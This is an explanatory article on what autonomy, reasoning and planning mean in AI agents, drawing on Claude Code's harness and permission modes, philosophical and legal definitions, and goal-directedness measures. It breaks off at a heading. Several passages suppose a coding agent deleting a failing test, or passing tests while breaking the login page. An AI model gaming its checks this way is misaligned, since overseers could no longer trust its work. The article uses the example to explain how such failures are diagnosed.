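# Agency in AI systems: what autonomy, reasoning and planning are, and how to tell when they are present

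## What is an AI agent, and why do definitions of it disagree?

In the loosest usage, an AI agent is an artificial system that takes actions in an environment rather than only returning an answer. In late 2026 the word usually refers to a large language model (a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) running inside software that carries out its requests to edit files, run programs or send messages. People who call such a system an agent tend to have three properties in mind. Autonomy concerns how much the system does without a person, reasoning concerns how it gets from information to a conclusion, and planning concerns whether its current actions depend on where they will lead. Many descriptions of agents mention all three together, as if a system with one must have the others.

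### How a language-model agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It can write a command to run a set of tests, but a separate program has to execute the command. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, calls this program the "agentic harness". The harness supplies tools, which are functions such as reading a file or running a command. It also keeps the session record that the model reads at each step, and it enforces permissions, the rules on what the agent may do without asking.

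Anthropic's developer documentation describes the cycle that the harness runs. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions, a list of the tools and the history so far. The model responds with text, one or more tool calls (structured requests to use a tool), or both. The harness runs the calls, adds the results to the history and sends the updated history back to the model. One pass through this cycle is a turn. The cycle repeats until the model responds without a tool call, and the harness returns that response as the final answer. A developer can also cap the number of turns or the money spent.

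In an example from Anthropic, a programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of code and the tests are small programs that check it. On the first turn, the model requests the command that runs the tests, and three fail. On the second, it requests the contents of auth.ts and the test file. On the third, it requests an edit to auth.ts and then another run of the tests, which all pass. The fourth turn contains only text, one line saying the bug is fixed.

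The model makes an inference between the second turn and the third. The test output shows what went wrong, and the files contain the code, but typically neither shows which line is at fault. The model bases its edit on a conclusion it draws from both. The record of tool calls does not show how it reached that conclusion.

It is harder to tell whether the steps were planned in advance. The harness contains only the loop, not a list such as "test, read, edit, test again". The model may have settled on that order at the start, or it may have chosen each step in response to the last result, and the record would look the same either way. Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. In that mode the agent writes down a sequence of steps before taking any of them, although the written plan may not be what drives the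 later edits.

A person can intervene before any tool call that the harness holds for approval. In the manual mode that Anthropic describes, the agent asks for approval before file edits and shell commands, so the run above would produce three requests, one for the edit and one for each of the two test runs. If the programmer has already allowed the test command, only the edit request remains, and a mode that accepts edits automatically would remove that too. In auto mode, which recent versions use by default in interactive terminal sessions, a classifier (a program that sorts actions by risk) reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the programmer. When the harness refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The programmer can also interrupt at any point.

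The model, the bug and the fix could be the same in all of these modes. Claude Code can run any command the programmer could type at the terminal, and the permission settings determine which commands it may run without asking permission.

### Three families of definition

The broadest definition in common use comes from the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. An agent, write Russell and Norvig in *Intelligent Agents*, is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. For a software agent, file contents and keystrokes serve as sensory input, and writing a file counts as an action. They describe an agent's behaviour by a function

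$$f : P^* \to A$$

where $P^*$ is the set of all possible sequences of percepts (everything perceived so far) and $A$ is the set of actions. The coding agent fits neatly: the percept sequence is the session history, and the action is the next tool call.

Almost everything else qualifies too. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, lecture slides based on the textbook, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. A chat model also qualifies, since Russell and Norvig accept environments that consist only of keyboard input and characters on a screen. They point out that a pocket calculator would pass, as an agent that "chooses" to display 4 after receiving 2 + 2, but that this description would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, and explicitly not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. It is reasonable for that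 purpose, but it cannot settle whether a particular product is an agent.

Computer scientists who were building software agents in the 1990s wanted something narrower. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, worried that the word might become a "noise" term, and they separated two usages. Their "weak notion" requires four properties:

- autonomy: the system operates without the direct intervention of humans or others and has some control over its actions and internal state;
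- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with humans, through some kind of language;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does not merely respond.

Their stronger notion adds concepts that people normally apply to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation.

A thermostat is autonomous and reactive, but it fails the weak notion because it doesn't communicate with anyone or take initiative. A chat model converses well, but its pro-activeness is doubtful because it only produces output in reply to a message. The coding agent is more clearly pro-active, since nobody told it to read the test file or to run the tests again after the edit. Its autonomy depends on the permission mode. If a person approves every edit and command, it operates only partly "without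 direct intervention".

Wooldridge's later textbook chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, loosened this definition, requiring only that an agent be capable of autonomous action in its environment to meet its design objectives. Reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability became requirements for an *intelligent* agent. By this definition the thermostat is an agent, but not an intelligent one. Wooldridge also observed that goal-directed behaviour is easy to produce, since any procedure a programmer writes to achieve some effect has it. It is harder to pursue a goal while noticing that circumstances have changed. A script that applies a fixed patch to auth.ts is also meant to make tests pass, but it would apply the same patch whatever the test output contained.

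Philosophers begin from human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard conception to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this conception, a being has agency if and only if it can act intentionally. Acting intentionally means, roughly, acting for a reason, and a reason combines a goal with a view of how to attain it. If someone turns on a light and thereby unintentionally alerts a burglar, what they did still counts as an action because it was intentional under the description "turning on the light".

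Davidson's work also provided the basis for a causal theory, which says that the agent's mental states must cause the behaviour in the right way. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. The desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. By this standard, the coding agent acted only if something inside it represented passing the tests as the goal and the edit as a means to it, and those states produced the edit. The fact that the edit made the tests pass is not enough to show this.

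Philosophers who hold that beliefs and desires must really exist inside a system deny that a thermostat has them. Others say a system has them whenever ascribing them predicts its behaviour well, which makes agency partly relative to an observer. Whether the chat model and the coding agent have them is an open question. Davidson reserved such attitudes for humans because he thought they require competence in language, which a thermostat lacks and a language model arguably has. The encyclopedia also describes a rival account of "minimal agency" by Barandiaran and colleagues, which replaces mental representation with a requirement for metabolic self-maintenance that bacteria meet and all three artificial systems fail.

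Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Inference* that AI kept the weak notion of agency, which stresses autonomy and goal-directedness, and that these two properties don't cover everything people want "agency" to mean. They return to Davidson and require that an action be based on beliefs and desires, follow rationally from them and be explicable by them. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) gives a definition closer to engineering, in which an agent has four components, $(G, \Pi, M, E)$: a goal specification, a generator that works out courses of action while the system runs, a persistent memory, and an interface to an environment. Foster deliberately excludes a bare language model, which lacks persistent memory, and any system whose responses a developer fixed beforehand.

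Applied to the three examples, the definitions give these results:

| Definition | Thermostat | Chat model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving and acting (Russell and Norvig) | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Weak notion (Wooldridge and Jennings) | Not an agent | Doubtful | Agent, less clearly so under manual approval |
| Intentional action (Anscombe, Davidson) | Not an agent, on realist views | Disputed | Disputed |
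| Courses of action generated at runtime (Foster) | Not an agent | Not an agent without memory and goals | Agent |

Much of the disagreement arises because these definitions were written for different purposes. Russell and Norvig wanted a vocabulary for designing any AI system, while Foster wants to identify the systems that existing software abstractions handle badly. The philosophers were explaining how the things a person does differ from the things that merely happen to them.

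### Company definitions and the law

Companies have also defined agents. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), which itself treats being an agent as a matter of degree along five dimensions, quotes two of these definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The two definitions can classify the same system differently. A fixed script that runs tests, requests a patch from a model, applies it and runs the tests again could fit OpenAI's definition, because it could accomplish the task independently. It would not fit Anthropic's, because the script, not the model, would be directing the process.

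In *Lost in Definition*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, checked leading firms' definitions for seven features: autonomy, reliance on a language model, learning from feedback, memory, planning or reasoning, collaboration, and perception of the environment. Autonomy was the only feature that all the firms required. CSIS treats planning and reasoning as a single feature, which it describes as breaking a user's guidance into tasks and subtasks. That is a fair description of one part of planning, but it provides no separate test for reasoning.

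The agreement on autonomy is also thinner than it looks. CSIS found that IBM and Amazon's cloud division AWS describe a spectrum that starts with simple agents following strict rules. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, whereas McKinsey, the consultancy, suggests that anyone who has asked a model for a sonnet has already met a rudimentary agent. Researchers were in much the same position a generation earlier, when Wooldridge reported a consensus that autonomy was central and "little agreement beyond this". Nor does the word have one meaning in the older literature. Russell and Norvig call an agent autonomous to the extent that it relies on what it has perceived and learned, and not on knowledge its designer built in. A thermostat that runs all winter with nobody touching it is highly autonomous in the sense of Wooldridge and Jennings and has no autonomy at all in this one. (Later attempts to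 put autonomy on a scale have had to choose between such meanings.)

According to CSIS, confusion over the definition causes problems when governments buy AI systems. An office that orders "agentic capabilities" may receive little more than a chatbot, or a system that acts more independently than the office realised.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, regulates "AI systems" rather than "agents". The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page lists autonomy and inference as separate elements. An AI system operates "with varying levels of autonomy", and it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) require only a little autonomy. A system that needs a person to type in its input is still independent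 enough if it generates an output that nobody specified exactly, so a chat model meets the requirement.

Inference is a stricter condition than autonomy. The Commission cites an international standard that defines inference as reasoning from known premises to conclusions, and excludes systems that run only on rules people wrote. A simple thermostat would therefore meet the autonomy condition but not the inference condition. The guidelines treat inference as the key to autonomy, but a system has to meet both conditions.

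Planning is not part of the definition, and the Commission's guidelines do not treat it as sufficient. They exclude a chess program that uses minimax, a method that looks ahead through possible moves and replies, because it applies predefined rules and does not learn from data. But the same guidelines list search methods among the techniques that enable inference, so the boundary is unclear. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

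The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the term "agent" has no legal definition and that existing legal categories cover agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) takes the same view of every agent, from those that need human confirmation for each action to those that need none. The coding agent therefore counts as an AI system whether it runs in manual mode, with three approvals, or in auto mode, with none.

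### Working definitions

The word "agent" covers so much that it is more useful to ask about autonomy, reasoning and planning separately. *Autonomy* is the extent to which a system acts without a person deciding or approving its steps. *Reasoning* is reaching a conclusion from premises through steps that the conclusion depends on. *Planning* is representing the future outcomes of actions and choosing what to do now because of those outcomes.

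## Are autonomy, reasoning and planning different properties?

When the coding agent is about to edit auth.ts, its autonomy depends on who decides whether the edit goes ahead and who could stop it. A programmer can change this by switching the permission mode, without changing the model. In this respect, autonomy is a relation between a system and the people who control it.

Reasoning and planning, by contrast, concern the process that produces the system's output. If the agent reasons, it should reach a different conclusion from a different premise, such as an error message that points to another function. If it plans, it should choose differently when the same edit would have different consequences, for instance when saving the file would automatically publish it to customers.

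In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", which makes autonomy a design decision. They note that earlier work used "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably. In their account, an agent's habit of seeking approval affects its autonomy, while its ability to change things with tools affects its agency, so one agent can have more agency but less autonomy than another.

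*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring something similar inside the model. It defines "independent operation" as the degree to which a system proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification. The proposed measurement, which the paper does not test, uses probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. This inclination is a property of the model, unlike permission, and how much an agent does without a person depends on both. An agent with full permission may still stop to ask which of two fixes the programmer prefers, and if the harness holds its edits, it will wait even when inclined to continue.

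### Seven cases

| System | Autonomy | Reasoning | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled backup script | High | No | No |
| Route planner | Low | Very narrow | Yes |
| Theorem prover | Low | Yes | No, in the simplest kind |
| Game player that learned without a model of its world | High within the game | No | Disputed |
| Chat model that reasons | Low | Yes, if its steps produce the answer | Possible |
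| Coding agent that asks before every step | Low | Yes | Possible |
| The same coding agent working alone | High | Yes | Possible |

A backup script can have autonomy without reasoning or planning. At two o'clock each morning it copies a folder to another disk, and nobody approves the copy. The person who wrote it foresaw that a disk might fail, but the script contains only a time and a copy command. It doesn't represent future events, as planning requires, or draw conclusions, as reasoning requires.

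A simple theorem prover applies rules of inference to a set of axioms until it derives the theorem. Its conclusion depends strictly on its premises, so removing one axiom can make the proof impossible. It starts when someone runs it and changes nothing outside itself. Some provers come closer to planning by working backwards from the theorem or ranking steps by how promising they look, but a simple prover derives whatever it can without doing either.

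The route planner compares where each road leads and recommends the first turn because of the arrival time at the end. It plans with almost no autonomy, since a person asks for the route and then decides whether to drive it. It is less clear that it plans without reasoning, because "This route is the fastest" is a conclusion drawn from premises about distances and speeds. But a system can plan at length while reasoning only very narrowly. The planner can work out a route across a continent and be unable to draw any other conclusion from the same map.

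The last two rows of the table give the cleanest comparison, because the model, the bug and the tools are the same and only the programmer's role differs. A refused edit may send the run in another direction, but it does not change what the model can infer or foresee. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how people assign causes, uses the same contrast in its scenarios, varying an AI agent's autonomy while keeping its efficacy, generality and goal complexity fixed.

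Commercial products show a similar spread. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) rated four of them as they stood in February 2025, on scales from 0 to 3. Microsoft's Copilot Agents ran continuously but scored 0 for reasoning, because they handled repeatable tasks in one shot. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 2 for reasoning but worked in separate sessions and could not act on its environment. Copilot Chat scored low on both reasoning and continuous operation, and OpenAI's Operator scored high on both. Some of the ratings are estimates because the companies had not published all the details.

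These ratings separate autonomy from the other two properties, but they do not separate reasoning from planning. Wissuchek and Zschech define reasoning as the "capability to process and plan tasks", and a system reaches level 1 by breaking a task into subgoals or searching through sequences of actions. They took this combination from the literature. Of the characteristics they collected from twelve survey papers, only "planning formulation or reasoning" appeared in all twelve. Boddy and Joseph similarly think that benchmarks for agents mix up agency with intelligence by scoring reasoning, tool selection and completed tasks.

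Some combinations of these properties are hard to find. Planning without reasoning may not exist, depending on how broadly "reasoning" is defined. A language model that reasons well but cannot plan would also be surprising, since a model that can infer why a line of code fails can often infer what a new line would do. It is also hard to name a system that works alone for a long time in changing surroundings without planning.

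### Agency as a profile

Several researchers describe agency as a set of properties that a system can have to different degrees. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises two such accounts. Floridi and Sanders list interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Neither list includes reasoning or planning by name.

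Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, does include planning, as one of five dimensions:

- goal-directedness: the system aims for certain states in many situations and maintains them when something disturbs them;
- autonomy: it functions without deliberate intervention from outside, and at a minimum starts its own behaviour;
- efficacy: its behaviour affects the world without someone else's mediation;
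- planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or predicts far ahead;
- intentionality: it acts for reasons, for which it is enough to have beliefs and to be able to reflect on one's reasons and revise or endorse them.

Dung treats goal-directedness as the most basic of the five dimensions of agency. A robot that picks its movements at random can move and knock things over without help, but Dung argues that real independence requires goals of one's own. A system therefore needs some goal-directedness to score above zero on any of the other four dimensions. Those four are conceptually independent of each other, so a system could score high on any combination of them and low on the rest. For example, people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, score high on every dimension except efficacy.

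This supports separating the three properties, but Dung divides agency differently. Whether a person must approve each edit mainly affects what Dung calls efficacy, which depends on how far a human is "in the loop". Dung's autonomy depends on who starts the activity and, at higher levels, on how much of the behaviour the system learned. A coding agent that works alone for an hour after someone types a request would therefore score low on Dung's autonomy and higher on efficacy. Dung has no dimension for reasoning. The closest is acting for reasons, which requires far more of a system than deriving a theorem does.

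Dung's notion of planning also differs from the working definition, which explains why the game player is a disputed case. Dung requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, the value something has because of what it makes possible later. The game player has this sensitivity because its training favours the highest total reward over time, so it learns to give up points now for more points later. But it stores only how well each move tends to turn out, not the positions that follow, so it doesn't choose moves because of represented outcomes. Dung places the explicit calculation of outcomes under a high level of goal-directedness instead. A traditional route planner does represent outcomes, but it lacks the learned sensitivity because programmers supplied its map and search method. Dung does not count hard-wired behaviour of this sort towards agency.

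Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give a longer list. Chai is a computer scientist and Railton a philosopher, and their seven capacities are:

1. representation of the environment, of the system's own state and of the behaviours open to it;
2. goal-directedness, having goals or values and directing resources towards them;
3. expectation, assigning expected values to the available behaviours;
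4. decision-making, selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis or another;
5. planning and self-monitoring, forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time;
6. learning from the difference between what the system expected and what it observed;
7. autonomy, exercising the other six more or less without external control or intervention.

By this definition, autonomy is a condition on the other six capacities rather than a separate ability, so we can ask about it for each capacity in turn. A driverless taxi plans its own route, but the passenger sets the destination, so the taxi is autonomous in its planning but not in its choice of goal. Similarly, Chai and Railton observe that people set the goals for most current AI agents, and the systems form sub-goals and plans.

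The definition also implies that the backup script has hardly any autonomy, because it has hardly any of the six capacities to exercise. That is a reasonable use of the word when studying sophisticated agents, but the broader use is more helpful when deciding what to supervise, because a script can replace good copies with damaged ones overnight without anyone's approval, whether or not it has expectations.

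Chai and Railton leave logical reasoning out of the seven and group it with additions that make agency more sophisticated, such as episodic memory and communication with other agents. Under their scheme, a system can therefore plan without reasoning logically, though they also discuss reasoning and planning together as fundamental to sophisticated agents.

Wilson and colleagues have a different argument against separating these properties. They hold that "autonomy" and "intentionality" are roughly interchangeable when describing an action, because acting independently is tied to one's own intentions, beliefs and desires. The two coding agents in the table count against this, because whatever intentions they have are the same, but they differ in who decides. Wilson and colleagues could answer that by "autonomy" they mean self-government, which no permission setting can provide. That is a legitimate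 meaning, but we would then need another name for what the setting changes.

### Is planning just reasoning about action?

Philosophers distinguish theoretical reasoning, which changes what one believes, from practical reasoning, which changes what one intends to do. If planning means working out what to do, it seems to be practical reasoning. In *Reasons for Action and Practical Reasoning*, Alvarez (2010) argues that the reasoning itself is the same in both cases, and that it is practical because it serves a goal, its premises show the action to be good, and it can conclude in an action or a decision. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) present a similar view in their AI lecture slides, dividing practical reasoning into deliberation, which settles what to achieve, and means-ends reasoning, which settles how to achieve it and produces plans.

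Much of this objection is right. If it holds, planning is one kind of reasoning, and every planner reasons, including the route planner. But the theorem prover reasons without choosing a course of action, so evidence that a system reasons well would not show that it plans.

It is also unclear whether reasoning includes making a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes three views, on which practical reasoning ends in a belief about what one ought to do, in an intention, or in the action itself. Its example of weakness of will is a person who judges that they should go back to work on a paper but reads a mystery novel for another hour. On the first view, this person has finished reasoning but still has not decided what to do. A coding agent could likewise write that it ought to run all the tests and end the session without running them.

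The philosopher Michael Bratman gives another reason to treat planning as a separate property: a plan continues to guide an agent after the reasoning that produced it has ended. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) used this idea to design an artificial agent with limited time to think. The world may change while an agent is thinking, in ways that undermine the assumptions behind its reasoning. An agent therefore benefits from plans that limit how much more thinking it has to do.

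"Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" uses "plan" to mean a course of action the agent has adopted, as opposed to a recipe, which is knowledge that certain actions have certain effects. In its design, a means-end reasoner takes an adopted plan and proposes ways to fill in the missing parts. A filter then discards options that conflict with existing plans, and the agent weighs only the rest. An override mechanism can reopen a plan when an unexpected problem or opportunity meets conditions set by the designer. Plans are partial, so an agent may decide to buy a book before deciding whether to pay by card or in cash. They are also fairly stable, because they would save the agent no thinking if it constantly reconsidered them.

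Suppose the coding agent has adopted a plan to repair auth.ts without touching the tests. The plan gives the agent a specific problem to solve, which is how to change auth.ts so that it works. It also rules out deleting the failing test, so the agent doesn't need to weigh that option. Another agent might reason from scratch on each turn and make the same edit without having a plan in Bratman's sense.

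*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, challenges Bratman using the theory of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from the outcomes of their choices. It defines planning as simulating the outcomes of future decisions with a model of the environment. The evidence comes from two-stage tasks, in which the first choice affects which options are likely to be available at the second stage. If an agent's first choice shifts when those probabilities or the second-stage rewards change, that is evidence of such simulation. According to the abstract, the simulation selects ends and means at the same time, so there is no point at which an intention closes deliberation and a separate search for means begins.

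This would weaken Bratman's division between deciding and planning, but not the distinction between planning and reasoning in general. The simple theorem prover still doesn't count as planning under the abstract's definition, because it doesn't simulate the outcomes of its decisions. Simulation alone also doesn't explain why an agent should keep to a plan that it could recompute at any moment. Bratman and colleagues' explanation is that thinking takes time and computation.

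### Do the capacities come as a package?

Chai and Railton call their seven capacities a connected "functional kind". Together, the capacities let a system work in a coordinated way, for example by pursuing a goal over time and across varied circumstances. They can also strengthen one another. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, played better as its developers removed human input. Chai and Railton take this as a sign that learning, agency and autonomy can combine to improve problem-solving. If the capacities form one kind, it might seem a mistake to consider them separately.

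Capacities can work well together without each requiring the others. Chai and Railton give the example of a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan. Without help, it still swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to anchor itself on a coral reef.

We should also expect these properties to occur together more often in animals than in machines. Dung points out that all living things have at least minimal goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, whereas artificial systems may lack any of them. An organism has to keep itself alive, but an engineer can build a route planner that never moves, or a prover that does nothing until someone gives it a theorem, and rely on people for the rest.

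### Does long unsupervised work require planning?

A more practical objection is that the distinction holds in simple cases but is merely verbal for the systems people care about. On this view, anything that works for long without supervision in an open environment has to plan. Chai and Railton's discussion of driverless taxis gives this some support. A taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action, so the car must form its own sub-plans and sometimes revise them with no time for human review.

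This is plausible as a claim about what it takes to succeed. The backup script can run for years only because its surroundings barely change, and renaming one folder may be enough to break it. A coding agent that works alone on a large program for a day will probably achieve little unless it represents the effects of its edits. But a programmer can give full permission to an agent that plans badly, and that agent will be just as autonomous even though it fails. The driverless car acts autonomously with very little planning when it brakes to avoid a collision, because it has no time to consult a person and hardly any time to compare possible futures.

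The distinction also matters for deciding what to fix. Suppose the coding agent, working alone, deletes the failing test to get rid of the error. It may have misread the error and concluded that the test was obsolete, which is a failure of reasoning. Or it may have understood the error but not foreseen that, without the test, a broken login page could reach customers, which is a failure of planning. If the programmer now requires approval for every deletion, only the agent's autonomy changes. The programmer may catch the next bad deletion, but the agent will be no better at reading errors or foreseeing consequences.

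## Is there a fact about whether a system pursues a goal?

A programmer who finds that the coding agent has deleted a failing test might conclude that it was trying to make the tests pass rather than repair the login code. That conclusion attributes a goal to the agent. Planning depends on goals, and on Dung's account so does every other dimension of agency. But a goal isn't visible the way a file edit is. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a goal is something inside the system or only a convenient way for an observer to predict what the system does.

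### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tied goals to prediction. An observer taking what he called the physical stance uses the laws of physics and a thing's construction to predict what it will do. An observer taking the intentional stance predicts the thing's behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. On this view, a system has a goal if attributing the goal helps to predict its behaviour, whether or not anyone has found the goal inside it.

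*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone directly, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as short as "keep the room near the setting" and predicts the same thing. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network picks strong moves even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

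So a system can have a goal in Dennett's sense without planning. The network reacts only to the current board position, but the intentional stance still predicts its moves.

### Comparing two explanations

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe the same system in two ways. As a "device", it follows a rule that maps what it has observed to an action. As an "agent", it has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. Each description gives the observed behaviour some probability. If the observer starts with no preference between them, Bayes' rule gives

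$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the behaviour averaged over the possible goals, and $M_d$ is its probability averaged over the possible rules.

Almost any behaviour fits some rule, but the device explanation isn't always the more probable one, because there are so many possible rules that each starts with very little probability. In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. A rule could depend on the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it, so there were more than 100 trillion possible deterministic rules. There were only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

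When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was over 200 million times more probable than the agent explanation. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. On a clumsier path, it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. The odds of an agent were then nearly 100,000 to 1, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident. Random movement fitted both explanations badly, and the calculation gave an 8% probability of an agent.

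These results depend on what the observer considers possible, as Orseau and colleagues accept when they call the probability subjective. One triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the calculation classed it as a device. The researchers note that one might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls, but that goal was not among the four candidates.

### Changing what actions do

Another problem is that this method considers only what a system actually does. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently.

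Their test is a series of experiments. In the simplest example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The experimenter can then do the following, giving the mouse enough trials to learn about each change:

1. Put the cheese on the left 90% of the time. A mouse that is after the cheese starts to choose left.
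2. Alter the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way. The mouse reverses its choice to compensate.
3. Disconnect the mouse's choice from where it ends up. It should now stop responding to changes in the cheese's location, because nothing it does makes a difference. If it still responds, something other than the consequences is driving its behaviour.
4. Make the chance of getting cheese independent of the mouse's position. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

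Kenton and colleagues prove that a general version of this procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals, given strong assumptions. For instance, agents must always choose the best available policy, and the experimenter must be able to make every change the procedure calls for. One of the assumptions fails when agents share a goal, so the procedure counts a person and a robot helping them as a single agent.

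A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process pass when taken together. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is fixed after training, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different world.

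The coding agent could do better than the thermostat here, even though the model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed during a session. Suppose the tests run on a compiled copy of auth.ts, so edits have no effect until the program is rebuilt. If a note in the project explains this and the agent adds a rebuild step, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do. The same kind of experiment could separate the two goals the programmer was wondering about. If the failing test is wrong and passing it would break the login page, an agent whose goal is to pass the tests will break the page, while one whose goal is a working login will leave the test failing or correct it.

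### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a measure of degree, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better a goal-based prediction of a system's behaviour does than a guess that treats all actions as equally likely.

The calculation starts with a candidate goal, written as a utility function $U$ that gives each outcome a value. A system might pursue the goal well or badly, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success. For each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, in order to assume as little as possible about the system. For a single choice, these policies have the form

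$$\pi_\beta(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a')}}$$

where $U(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$. When $\beta$ is zero, all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, the policy settles on the best one. The score uses whichever $\beta$ best predicts the system's real behaviour $\pi$. With $n$ possible actions,

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln \pi_\beta(a)] - \ln\frac{1}{n}$$

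Suppose the coding agent has four options: edit auth.ts, edit the test, delete the test or stop. The candidate goal assigns 1 to editing auth.ts and 0 to everything else. If the agent always edits auth.ts, the best goal-based prediction gives that action a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0. The score is then $0 - \ln\frac{1}{4} = \ln 4$, or about 1.39 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

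If the agent edits auth.ts 70% of the time and takes each of the other three options 10% of the time, the best value of $\beta$ is $\ln 7$, which reproduces these percentages. The expected log-probability is $0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.1$, or about −0.94, and adding 1.39 gives 0.45.

| How often the agent edits auth.ts | How often it takes each other option | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | 1.39 |
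| 70% | 10% | 0.45 |
| 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Never | 33.3% | 0.29 |

In the last row, an agent that never does what the goal recommends scores higher than one that acts at random. MacDermott and colleagues explain that consistently working against a goal is as unlikely to be an accident as pursuing it. With only two options, a mouse that always walks away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always walks towards it. They suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than chance, but don't do this themselves. The maximum score also increases with the number of options and adds up over successive decisions, so a high score may partly reflect a long task.

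A more serious limitation is that somebody has to supply the candidate goal. MacDermott and colleagues can search a class of goals for the one that best predicts the system's actions, but the class can't be too broad. If it includes goals about the system's own actions, any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, because its goal could be to do exactly what it does. They therefore think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative. If the class is too narrow, it may leave out the system's actual goal, and the score will be misleadingly low.

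One of their experiments shows how a search can find a different goal from the intended one. In a small grid with a cliff along one edge, they widened the target from one square to four and calculated the best policy each time. The score for the intended goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing it. When they searched over possible goals instead, the score stayed at about 35. The policy kept heading for the nearest target squares, so the goal of reaching those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal it was optimal for.

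The measure also covers only the situations a system has been in. If every edit that passes the tests also repairs the login page, the goal of passing the tests and the goal of repairing the page predict the agent's behaviour equally well. Their predictions differ only when the agent can do one without the other, and a log of ordinary runs may contain no such case. An agent may also score low because it tries and fails, which Everitt and colleagues attempt to correct for by comparing what a model does with what it is able to do. MacDermott and colleagues recommend reading the score as evidence about goal-directedness, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals.

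### Four choices behind any verdict

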